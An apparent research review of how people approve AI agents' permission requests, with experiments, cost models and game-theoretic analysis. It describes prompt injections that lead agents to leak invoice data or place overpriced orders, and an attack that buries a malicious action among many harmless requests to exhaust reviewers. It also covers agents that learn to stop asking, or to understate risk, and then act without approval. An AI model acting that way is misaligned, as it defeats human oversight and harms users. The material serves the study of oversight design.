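Reviewers did much better in two independent experiments. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, analysed 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who had to decide on every action refused 59.6% of these seven actions and approved 94% of the rest. They did worst on an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 approved, perhaps because they thought it was helpful. They refused about 68% of the other six.

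A second group in Yan's experiment answered only ten requests, seven of them overreach, because a model had already approved eight of the necessary actions. A well-designed charge is supposed to have roughly this effect, leaving fewer requests and a larger share that deserve attention. But this group refused 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the people who saw all 18 requests, and the difference could easily be chance. Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about long queues. It does suggest that a shorter queue won't make people more careful if they weren't already tired.

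A third group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32), though Yan recruited some of the group separately, so the assignment wasn't fully random. Setting the rules may have made people feel protected, but Yan didn't test this.

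In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) varied the information shown in permission requests. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file and then ask permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so nothing in the request looks wrong. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, using one of four request designs.

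People approved 55% of the malicious requests when the prompt gave a short description of the action. They approved 43% when it included the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it also included the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. A fourth design combined the facts from the log into one statement of what the action would do, and people approved 24%. This last improvement is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The gain from the plainest prompt to the fullest is much larger, but the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and people approved slightly fewer of the harmless requests.

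| Experiment | Reviewers | Requests that deserved refusal | Of those, share refused | Other requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, every action | 34 non-developers | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 94.1% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 91.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues, joined statement | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 85.8% |

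Anthropic's testers each saw only one dangerous request, in some cases after 50 ordinary commands, which may explain much of the gap between Anthropic's result and the others. Yan's participants met something objectionable every two or three requests. They also read plain descriptions rather than commands, and their sessions lasted only about 11 minutes. Danger is rare in real work with a coding agent, as it was in Anthropic's experiment, but neither experiment matches the consequences a reviewer would face for a real mistake.

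### What developers say they do

Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 coding agent users. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference small enough to be chance. Approving without close review is often reasonable, for example for web searches, but 21% of respondents said they often did it when the agent wanted to read passwords or other sensitive files.

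Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review requests more carefully. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve freely may run into more problems, which could explain the association.

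*Let the Agent Do It?* combined 18 interviews with a survey in which 107 practitioners answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee noticed that the agent kept asking for similar things and said, "So after that, I stopped caring". But on another question, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions. Because the answers varied this much with the wording, we can't use them to estimate how many dangerous requests people would catch.

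People can also believe they are being careful when they aren't. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily found defects that caused a visible failure, but they often missed the others while feeling highly confident, partly because they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed them. Someone reviewing a permission request usually has no visible failure to notice either, because the action hasn't happened yet.

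Better displays may not prevent overconfidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of how people check the steps of an agent that operates a computer. Hossain and colleagues report that an interface from this work helped people find errors faster but made them more confident when they were wrong.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports of accidents from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 105 involved problems with user review, usually because the user had turned approval off. Weaknesses in the software around the model played a part in 218, and the model's own mistakes in 168. The reports show what happens when review fails, but not how often it fails, because people rarely post about the times they read a request and refused it.

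Even so, many products depend on people reading the prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found approval gates in 15 of the 21 production systems it examined, but only five of the academic papers in its comparison addressed them. It rates approval gates as a strong but tiring safeguard, because a person must consent to every sensitive action. Anthropic's experiment suggests that they are weaker than this rating implies. A gate guarantees that someone clicked, which helps assign responsibility but doesn't show that the person considered the action.

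### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that a more basic problem than tiredness is that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator still has to take over in the unusual cases the machine can't handle. Someone who leaves the coding to an agent gradually loses the skill to judge its code, and loses track of what it is doing from moment to moment.

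They add that the decline could reinforce itself. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward requests that are easy to approve, and later reviewers will have even less reason to stop and think.

This position paper presents no new data. Research on automation and the experiments above support its claim that people often supervise badly, but the evidence that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of skill is much weaker. That evidence comes largely from other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts, and studies of different uses of AI, such as one that measured reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. The lower catch rates late in Anthropic's sessions don't show a lasting loss of skill either, since reviewers might recover after a night's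 sleep. To test for one, researchers would need to follow the same reviewers over months and compare them with similar people who kept doing the work themselves. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues give no example of it in permission requests.

They do consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for authority to act in the middle of a plan. That is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt. The higher interruption rate among experienced Claude Code users may be a small sign that some already have.

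One of their proposals is to plant known errors in reviewers' ordinary work and give anyone who misses them a break, a different task or more training. This would help whether or not the skill loss is real, because an organisation could measure the share of errors its reviewers catch instead of guessing from approvals. Planted errors would also raise the share of requests that deserve refusal, which might keep reviewers in practice. However, checking planted requests takes some of the reviewers' attention, which the proposal is meant to protect, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

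### Why people push back on plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is the agent's written proposal for a task, made after it reads the files but before it changes them. Part of the difference is probably that some users reject plans they mostly like because they want a change. Claude Code's documentation, *Permission modes*, lists three ways to approve a finished plan and an option to keep planning, which a user who wants one change would presumably choose. Anthropic doesn't say how many rejections are of this kind.

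Plans are also rarer than commands, so people may have more patience for them. But if Anthropic's testers are typical, this can't be the main explanation. They caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, before many prompts could have worn them down.

Larger stakes might explain some of the extra scrutiny of plans. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 70% of practitioners said they supervise more closely when the work is important or risky. But if people paid attention in proportion to danger, they would review commands more closely than plans, because a single command can destroy a database, while a plan can't delete anything by itself and a bad one mainly wastes the user's time. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers step in when an agent misunderstands the task and 54% when it takes a wrong or overcomplicated approach, but only 34% when it is about to run a risky command.

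Making the content of requests clearer has the best experimental support as a way to improve review. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught far more malicious requests when the prompt explained what the action would do. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other sensitive types of action without close review. A plan helps the reviewer in a similar way, because it describes the work in ordinary language and the user already knows what they wanted.

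None of these studies planted a dangerous step in a plan, so the 39% doesn't show that people would notice one. The commands that follow a good plan can also be unsafe. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. In the invoice example, a plan to send the auditor summary totals would have deserved approval, because the agent hadn't yet read the supplier's note.

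## When is a request worth what it costs?

A permission request is worth sending if the expected harm it prevents is greater than its cost. Suppose an agent is about to delete a directory of old build files, and there is a 1% chance that the directory contains something the user still needs. Losing it would waste 1,000 minutes of work, so the expected loss from deleting without asking is 10 minutes. Asking a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions would reduce this to one minute. The request would save nine minutes on average and take two minutes of the reviewer's time, so the agent should send it.

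In general, the agent should ask when

p × r × H > c

where p is the chance of harm, r is the reviewer's catch rate, H is the size of the harm and c is the cost of the request.

Now suppose the reviewer is like the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The same request prevents only 1.36 minutes of harm and still takes two, so it is no longer worth making, even though the directory is as risky as before. It would break even at a catch rate of 20%, which the testers didn't reach even early in their sessions.

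### Asking less or reviewing better

When a reviewer is tired, not asking reduces the expected loss slightly, but restoring the reviewer's attention reduces it much more. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful actions, the expected loss from asking is 8.64 minutes of harm plus the two minutes spent on the request, or 10.64 in total. Not asking lowers the loss to 10 minutes, a saving of 0.64, while asking a reviewer who catches 90% lowers it to three, a saving of 7.64.

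A failed test can mean that the review needs fixing, but it never means that the action is safe. A charge for asking only reduces the number of requests, which doesn't help if reviewers were careless even before they got tired.

A rule that leaves out the catch rate can require reviews that prevent little harm. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, compare the cost of reviewing an action with the expected harm of leaving it unreviewed. In the simplest version of their model, an organisation should review everything if the harm is greater and nothing otherwise. If the expected harm were 10 and the cost two, it would review every deletion, even with a reviewer who approves nearly all the bad ones. They present the model as conceptual and note that nobody has estimated its parameters.

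Their model is useful for estimating the harm, H, because it accounts for how mistakes can spread. In one of their examples, a purchasing agent reads hidden instructions on a vendor's web page and places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review. If refusing the first order would have stopped the rest, H should include the loss on all forty.

### Where the rule comes from

The idea of accepting a cost to avoid a risky decision goes back at least to work on pattern recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out when a program that sorts items into categories should decline to answer. Suppose a mistake costs 1 and declining costs c. For two categories, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that the program should answer only if one of them has a probability above 1 − c. If declining costs 0.2,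 that probability must be above 80%. If declining costs more than 0.5, the program should always answer, because even a random guess would cost less on average.

In the directory example, asking costs two and a mistake costs 1,000, so Chow's rule would have the agent ask whenever the chance of harm is above 0.2%. But this treats the cost of asking as fixed, as if the reviewer always made the right decision. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey, notes that most of the literature makes the same simplification. The threshold rises to 0.22% if the reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions and to 1.47% if the reviewer catches 13.6%, so a 1% risk is worth asking the first reviewer about but not the second.

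Chow's program can only answer or decline, but an agent can also give up on the action. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes a program with a similar choice. LookOut, a Microsoft research program, read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in between, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was high. The thresholds depended on what each outcome was worth to the user. For example, unwanted help is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, so the program should be surer before acting.

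### When the reviewer refuses a good action

Reviewers also refuse harmless actions, and the rule so far ignores what that costs. Suppose that deleting the directory would save the user 40 minutes if nothing in it is needed, and that the reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of harmless actions. Each request then loses about two minutes on average (99% × 5% × 40), and the agent should ask when

p × r × H > c + (1 − p) × f × G

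where f is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer refuses and G is what a harmless action is worth. With the 90% reviewer, the request prevents nine minutes of harm and costs about four, so it still passes. The loss may be smaller in practice, because the agent can often find another way to do the task.

Even a low rate of wrong refusals matters, because nearly all requests are harmless. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people refused malicious requests about 31 percentage points more often with the clearest prompt than with the plainest. They also refused harmless requests about six points more often, though that difference could be chance. If these differences held for the directory, the additional correct refusals would save 3.1 minutes per request and the additional wrong ones would lose 2.3, before counting the longer reading time.

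Whether the agent should delete the directory, leave it alone, or ask for permission depends on the chance of harm and on the reviewer.

| Reviewer's catch rate | Delete without asking if the chance of harm is | Ask if it is | Leave the directory alone if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 0.4% to 26% | Above 26% |
| 13.6% | Below 2.9% | 2.9% to 4.0% | Above 4.0% |

A careless reviewer is worth asking only when the chance of harm falls within a narrow range. If the chance is lower, the agent might as well go ahead without asking, and if it is higher, the agent should drop the idea, because the reviewer would approve too many harmful deletions. The inequality misses this upper limit because it assumes that an agent that doesn't ask will act. At a 10% chance of harm, a request to the 13.6% reviewer easily passes the test, preventing 13.6 minutes of harm at a cost of about four.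 But asking and then following the answer would lose 54 minutes on average, while leaving the directory alone would lose nothing.

Some designs need a way to make agents more cautious when human review is poor. If a penalty for asking stops an agent from asking about a risky action, whether that helps depends entirely on what the agent does next.

### The cost of interrupting someone

The two minutes in the example is an average, and the real cost depends on what the reviewer is doing. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, also from 1999, call human attention "the most valuable and scarcest commodity" in people's dealings with computers. Their system estimated what a user was doing from signs such as the calendar, the open program and the sound in the room. It then calculated the expected cost of an interruption by weighting the cost in each possible state by that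 state's probability.

Suppose an interruption sets the reviewer back one minute when they are between tasks, which is 80% of the time, and six minutes when they are concentrating, for an average of two. A request that prevents 1.36 minutes of harm is then worth sending between tasks but not at a random time. An agent that can tell when the reviewer is between tasks should therefore ask about more things than one that can't.

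Horvitz and colleagues compared alerting a user immediately with waiting until they next checked their email. An alert was worth sending if the delay it avoided would have cost more than the interruption. They also noted that one alert covering several messages may cost less than separate alerts. The same could be true of permission requests, but combining them would do more harm than good if reviewers read only the first item and approved the rest.

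### The value of information

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected value of the best choice after hearing an answer, minus the expected value of the best choice now. Deleting the directory immediately is worth 29.6 minutes on average, because the likely saving outweighs the small risk. If the agent could first find out for certain whether the directory was needed, its choice would be worth 39.6 minutes on average. The difference is 10 minutes, so no reviewer's answer about this deletion can be worth more than that as information.

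Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966), and apply it to the clarifying questions of language models. Before asking, the model lists the possible answers, estimates how likely each one is, and works out what it would do after hearing it. In symbols, a question q is worth

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × V(after y) − V(now)

where the sum runs over the possible answers y, and V is the expected value of the best available action. The model asks the question with the highest value, if that value exceeds the cost of asking.

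A more common approach is to ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a set level, such as 90%, but this ignores the stakes. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, the model earned one point for guessing an animal and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis, so the same uncertainty justified more questions in the medical case. Across 20 combinations of task and cost, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18. The tests used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old, but the advantage of considering the stakes shouldn't depend on the model.

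A question can be about something important and still have no value, if every answer would lead to the same choice. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent planning a blend of ingredients for candy. Its records have outdated prices for glucose syrup and maltose, and correcting either one lowers the expected profit. But only the maltose correction changes the best blend, so the agent has no reason to ask about the price of glucose syrup.

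One study used 43 planning tasks that paired facts that changed the best plan with similar-sounding facts that didn't. Four leading models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't, so their questions only slightly favored the facts that mattered. The value of a question can also depend on what the agent already knows. In a task about scheduling rides, a 25-minute limit on each ride made no difference by itself but changed the best plan once the agent knew the other hidden facts.

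A permission request is also valuable because approval gives the agent authority to act. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) includes this authority when it calculates the value of a request. An answer has information value only if it changes what the agent believes, what it is authorised to do, or what its later actions are worth. A reviewer who knows no more about the directory than the agent does might still own the files, and so could authorise the action. If a request is mandatory, the agent should make it without calculating whether it is worthwhile.

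### The cost to later reviews

A request may also make the reviewer less careful with later ones. Suppose ten more requests like the one about the directory will follow, with a total expected harm of 100 minutes. If one extra request lowers the catch rate on all of them by two percentage points, the reviewer will let through two more minutes of harm on average. The extra request then costs four minutes in total, half of which shows up only in the results of other requests.

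The request is still worth sending to a reviewer who catches 90%. With one who catches 30%, it prevents three minutes of harm, which is more than the visible cost of two minutes but less than the full cost of four. An agent that considers only its own task would send it anyway. Charging the agent two minutes per request, on top of the reviewer's time, would make it account for the hidden cost. This is a Pigouvian tax applied to a single request. If the agent also ignores the reviewer's time, the charge has to cover all four minutes.

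The hidden cost of a request, the harm it does to later ones, varies. The last request of the day does no such harm if the reviewer recovers overnight, whereas a trivial request just before a series of risky changes could do a lot. A flat charge can only match the average, so it will discourage some requests that do almost no harm and allow others that do considerable harm. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models the case where several agents share a reviewer, so one agent's request may also affect later requests from other agents.

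To set the charge correctly, a designer would need to know how quickly reviewers lose attention. Anthropic's experiment gives catch rates for early and late in a session, but that isn't enough to work out how one more request affects the catch rate.

### Turan's tired reviewer

Turan explored the problem by simulating a reviewer who tires in a particular way. The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Software gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and every action that scores at or above a threshold goes to the reviewer. The reviewer's catch rate after ℓ requests is

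r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything for the first C requests, then loses two percentage points with each further request. After 40 more, the catch rate reaches 20% and stays there.

Lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more actions, so fewer dangerous ones go ahead unreviewed, but the reviewer misses more of the dangerous ones that arrive late. Turan tried different thresholds to find what share of actions should go to the reviewer to let through the least danger.

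| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at the best share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, sending everything was worse than sending about two thirds or three quarters. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and the result follows directly from that assumption.

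The numbers also depend on the set of actions. Turan counted 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, including those that only needed approval, such as discarding work that hadn't yet been shared. Real requests are dangerous far less often. If most actions are harmless, a designer might do best by sending a much smaller share for approval, provided the software can tell which ones are harmless.

The table also suggests that improving attention helps more than asking less. For a reviewer with a capacity of 10, sending the best share for review reduces the danger let through from 69% to 56%. Raising the capacity to 50 and still sending everything reduces it to 39%. The need for better reviewing may be greater than Turan's model implies, since the model starts with a perfect reviewer. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands when fresh, which is less than Turan's reviewer catches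 when exhausted.

Evidence from real code reviews is consistent with some decline in scrutiny, but doesn't confirm the curve. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. When each reviewer counted equally, the rise in approvals was smaller, from 30.5% to 36.6%. The reviewers may have become careless, or they may have learned which changes were good. They were also judging finished code rather than actions about to happen.

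If reviewers tire, an attacker can hide a malicious action behind many harmless ones. Turan simulated this with a reviewer with a capacity of 25. When the software sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. Penalizing the agent for asking might not deter such an attack, because an attacker who controls the agent has no reason to care about its score.

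### What the agent has to know

An agent can follow the asking rule only if it can estimate the chance of harm. If it puts the risk of deleting the directory at 0.1% when the risk is really 1%, it will value a request to the 90% reviewer at 0.9 minutes instead of nine, and won't send it at a cost of two minutes.

Agents are often badly overconfident about their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the chance that a proposed solution to a programming task was correct. Each model judged solutions by an agent built on the same model. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77%, but only 22% of the solutions worked. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, and 35% worked. An agent can fail to fix a bug without damaging anything, so these results don't directly show how well agents predict harm. Newer models may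 also do better. But an agent that doesn't notice its solution is wrong may well not notice that a command is dangerous.

At any positive charge, an overconfident agent asks less often than an agent with accurate estimates would. If it is certain that an action is safe, even the smallest charge will stop it from asking. If every estimate of harm were ten times too low, the designer could compensate by making the charge ten times smaller, but the errors aren't that regular. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, the models were about as confident when they failed as when they succeeded, so a lower charge would mostly produce more requests without making them better targeted.

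Telling the models to look for bugs before estimating their confidence reduced overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell about equally on good and bad solutions, which makes its average confidence more accurate but doesn't help decide which solutions to ask about. The other two models' confidence fell more on bad solutions, although with only 100 tasks those differences could be due to chance.

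Training can also make an agent's confidence estimates more accurate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state its confidence at each step of a task and rewarded it when that confidence matched the eventual result. In a simulated household, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained model could identify from the start which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much worse at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task, which is closer to what an agent needs when deciding whether to ask about a particular command.

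This kind of training needs examples of both outcomes, but serious harm is rare. At the 0.2% threshold from Chow's rule, one deletion in 500 destroys something important, so a developer would need to follow thousands of deletions to estimate the risk well. Some of the damage might not be discovered for months. If the agent's own risk estimate determines whether it incurs a charge, training could also teach it to understate the risk.

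*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different categories. Hendrickx and colleagues recommend setting the threshold from the program's observed error rates instead. For agents, this might mean separate thresholds for deletions, payments and messages, each based on how often such actions have gone wrong before. This method works even if the agent's risk estimates are inaccurate, as long as riskier actions tend to get higher estimates.

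An agent that estimates probabilities perfectly can still ask too little if it measures harm by the wrong values. If losing the files would take up 1,000 minutes of the user's time but the agent's objective counts the loss as 100, the agent will again value the request at 0.9 minutes. If the objective counts only completed tasks, every refusal is a loss, even one that protects the user, so a discretionary request isn't worth sending even when asking has no cost.

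LookOut avoided part of this problem by letting users enter their own values for the outcomes or set the thresholds directly. That works for calendar appointments, where a mistake mostly harms the user, but an agent's actions can also harm people who never chose its settings. Users' values may also differ widely. When Turan had a language model judge the 125 actions as three different reviewers, the pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of them safe and the cautious one 45.

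## Do charged agents ask better questions, or stop asking?

An agent has good reason to ask permission if it wants what its user wants but isn't sure what that is, and no reason if its objective counts only finished tasks. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) shows why with a model of one robot and one person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person knows what they want and chooses accordingly, waiting is never worse for the robot than the other two options, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the person might either allow the action or switch it off.

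Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to move a user's meeting. It estimates a 60% chance that the user would welcome the change, in which case both gain 10 points, and a 40% chance that the user would object, in which case both lose 10.

| What the agent does | User welcomes the change (60%) | User objects (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the meeting | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Drops the idea | 0 | 0 | 0 |
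| Asks, with no charge | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Asks, at a charge of 3 | 7 | −3 | 3 |
| Asks, at a charge of 5 | 5 | −5 | 1 |

When asking is free, it scores four points more than acting. If the charge is above four, the agent therefore stops asking and moves the meeting without permission. An agent that was only 30% sure of the user's approval would lose four points on average by acting, so if the charge were too high for it to ask, it would leave the meeting alone. A charge is most dangerous with confident agents, because they go ahead when they don't ask.

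Charging an overconfident agent for asking can do harm, even if the charge is small or matches what the user's time is worth. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 95% chance that the user will agree, when the true chance is 60%. It then expects to gain only half a point by asking. Without a charge, it still asks, because any doubt is enough reason to. With a charge of one point, it moves the meeting without asking, and does three points worse on average than if it had asked.

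The result also depends on how often the user objects to unwelcome changes. If the user objected to only 13.6% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, asking would beat acting by about half a point instead of four.

### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game from a single decision to a series and adds a cost for asking. At each step, a pretrained agent proposes an action, and a small policy added on top decides whether to carry it out ("play") or defer to a person ("ask"). At the same time, the person decides whether to "trust" the agent or "oversee" it. The proposed action goes ahead unless the agent asks and the person oversees, in which case the person can change it.

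Both players receive the same reward:

reward = −λ × (unsafe action) − c_ask × (agent asks) − c_over × (person oversees)

Each bracket equals 1 if the event in it happens and 0 if it doesn't. In one experiment, λ is 50 and each of the other costs is 0.1. If the agent's next step leads into lava, the rewards for that step are as follows.

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
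| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The best outcome by far is for the agent to ask and the person to oversee, but the game also has a bad outcome that neither player can escape alone, in which the agent never asks and the person always trusts. If the person always trusts, an agent that asks loses 0.1 and still ends up in the lava, so it has no reason to ask rather than play. If the agent never asks, a person who oversees loses 0.1 and changes nothing. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium however large λ is. It resembles a reviewer who approves everything and an agent that has learned not to ask.

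Overman and Bayati's first theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, which means that when either player changes its own behaviour, its gain equals the change in a single function shared by both players. The person's total value can also include an extra part that depends only on what the agent does. The second assumption, called "ask-burden", is that this extra part doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing. In other words, the person gets no separate benefit from being asked. The assumption would fail for a manager who relies on requests to keep track of an agent's work.

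Given both assumptions, Theorem 1 guarantees that if the agent gains by playing instead of asking at some step, the person doesn't lose by it. The theorem compares the two options with the person's behaviour held fixed, and it doesn't guarantee that either is safe. For example, when the person always trusts, both players end up in the lava whether the agent asks or plays, and playing just saves them 0.1 each. The theorem is trivial when the players share one reward, as in the main experiments, because whatever raises the agent's value then raises the person's by the same amount.

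In practice, it matters whether real agents have incentives like these. Overman and Bayati describe one case with separate rewards, in which the person can only allow an action or shut the agent down. They prove the ask-burden condition there by assuming that the person values the proposed action at least as much as the agent does. That assumption fails when an agent would finish its task by deleting files the user needs, which is the kind of case permission requests are for.

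Theorem 2 applies when the players share the reward and at least one pair of policies never carries out an unsafe action. Among the safe pairs, one has the lowest total cost of asking and overseeing, and neither player alone can reduce that cost without making the pair unsafe. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find this pair, and it doesn't cover unsafe actions the designer forgot to list.

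A further theorem gives a penalty large enough to make the highest-scoring pair of policies a safe one:

λ > (c_ask + c_over) / ((1 − γ) × η)

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before, and η is the lowest chance of a violation under any unsafe pair. With costs of 0.1 each, a γ of 0.99 and an η of 0.5, the penalty must exceed 40. But policies that sometimes choose at random can make violations arbitrarily rare, and then no such η exists. The proof also counts every violation at its full penalty, while the game discounts later steps, so the true threshold can be higher.

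### What the trained pairs learned

In the lava experiment, the agent learned an efficient route across a 10-by-12 grid before Overman and Bayati put lava on the route in three places. The simulated person could recognise lava but didn't know the best route, so when it oversaw a move, it replaced that move with a random safe one. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the share of steps at which the players intervened fell from about 50% to 28.2%.

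So training reached the good equilibrium in this case. But both players began by intervening about half the time, which gave them many chances to learn that asking and overseeing work together. A silent agent paired with an inattentive person would have had far fewer. The charge was also tiny compared with the harm. Asking and overseeing carried a combined charge of 0.2, which is worthwhile if the chance of lava is above 0.4%.

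Overman and Bayati then used 144 tasks in which an agent works with tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user asks the agent to give party guests access to a smart lock, but doesn't make clear who was invited or when the access should end. Asking lowers the score by 3, overseeing lowers it by another 3, and finishing the task raises it by 30. On this task, an agent and overseer who never intervene average −32, compared with about −18 if they always intervene and about 21 if they intervene only at the two risky steps.

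The pairs trained on 114 of the tasks and were tested on the other 30. Early in training, the agent asked at about 85% of risky steps and 40% to 50% of safe ones. After training, it asked at an average of 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones over ten runs. Charging for every request removed most of the unnecessary requests without removing any necessary ones.

However, the "human" in this experiment was a language model trained on the same reward as the agent. It oversaw 99.8% of risky steps, and oversight always worked in the simulation. At the first risky step in the lock task, acting without review loses 32 points on average. If the reviewer caught only 13.6% of bad actions, as Anthropic's testers did, asking would save the pair about 4.4 points but carry a 6-point penalty, so the same reward would teach the agent to stop asking.

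In one variant of the lava experiment, the agent lost 0.05 points each time it asked and the person lost 0.5 each time they oversaw. The pair still learned to avoid the lava, but the agent asked at about 40% of steps and the person oversaw at only about 32%, so at least one request in five got no review. Reviewers may well leave requests unread when the penalty is small for asking and large for reviewing. Overman and Bayati also prove a limit on how much the person can lose in such cases when the agent switches to playing. With these penalties and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 200 points, equal to four falls into the lava, so the theorem adds little reassurance to the experimental result.

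### Charging for every question

Most other training experiments involve clarifying questions. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) trained models to identify which of several similar objects a shopper means. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question carries a charge of 0.1, with a limit of three questions. If two jackets fit the description, guessing earns zero on average, while asking a question that distinguishes them and then answering correctly earns 0.9. Asking raises the expected score if it increases the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points, so the charge should deter only nearly useless questions.

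According to earlier studies, when a shopper's request fits more than one jacket, language models tend to pick one without asking which the shopper means. One way to train a model to ask is GRPO, in which the model attempts the same task several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average.

GRPO may have trouble teaching a model to ask more than once, because only about 9% of the training cases needed two or more questions. If every attempt in a group stops after one question, the model can't learn from that group that a second would have helped, however large the reward for asking it. So if an agent stops asking questions, lowering the charge might not make it ask more.

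Khebour and Krishnaswamy got better results by separating the decision to ask from the writing of the question. A model with fixed weights drafts both a question and an answer, and a small trained program picks one. This program chose the right number of questions more consistently than GRPO did. A similar separation might suit permission requests, since agents rarely have trouble writing the request itself.

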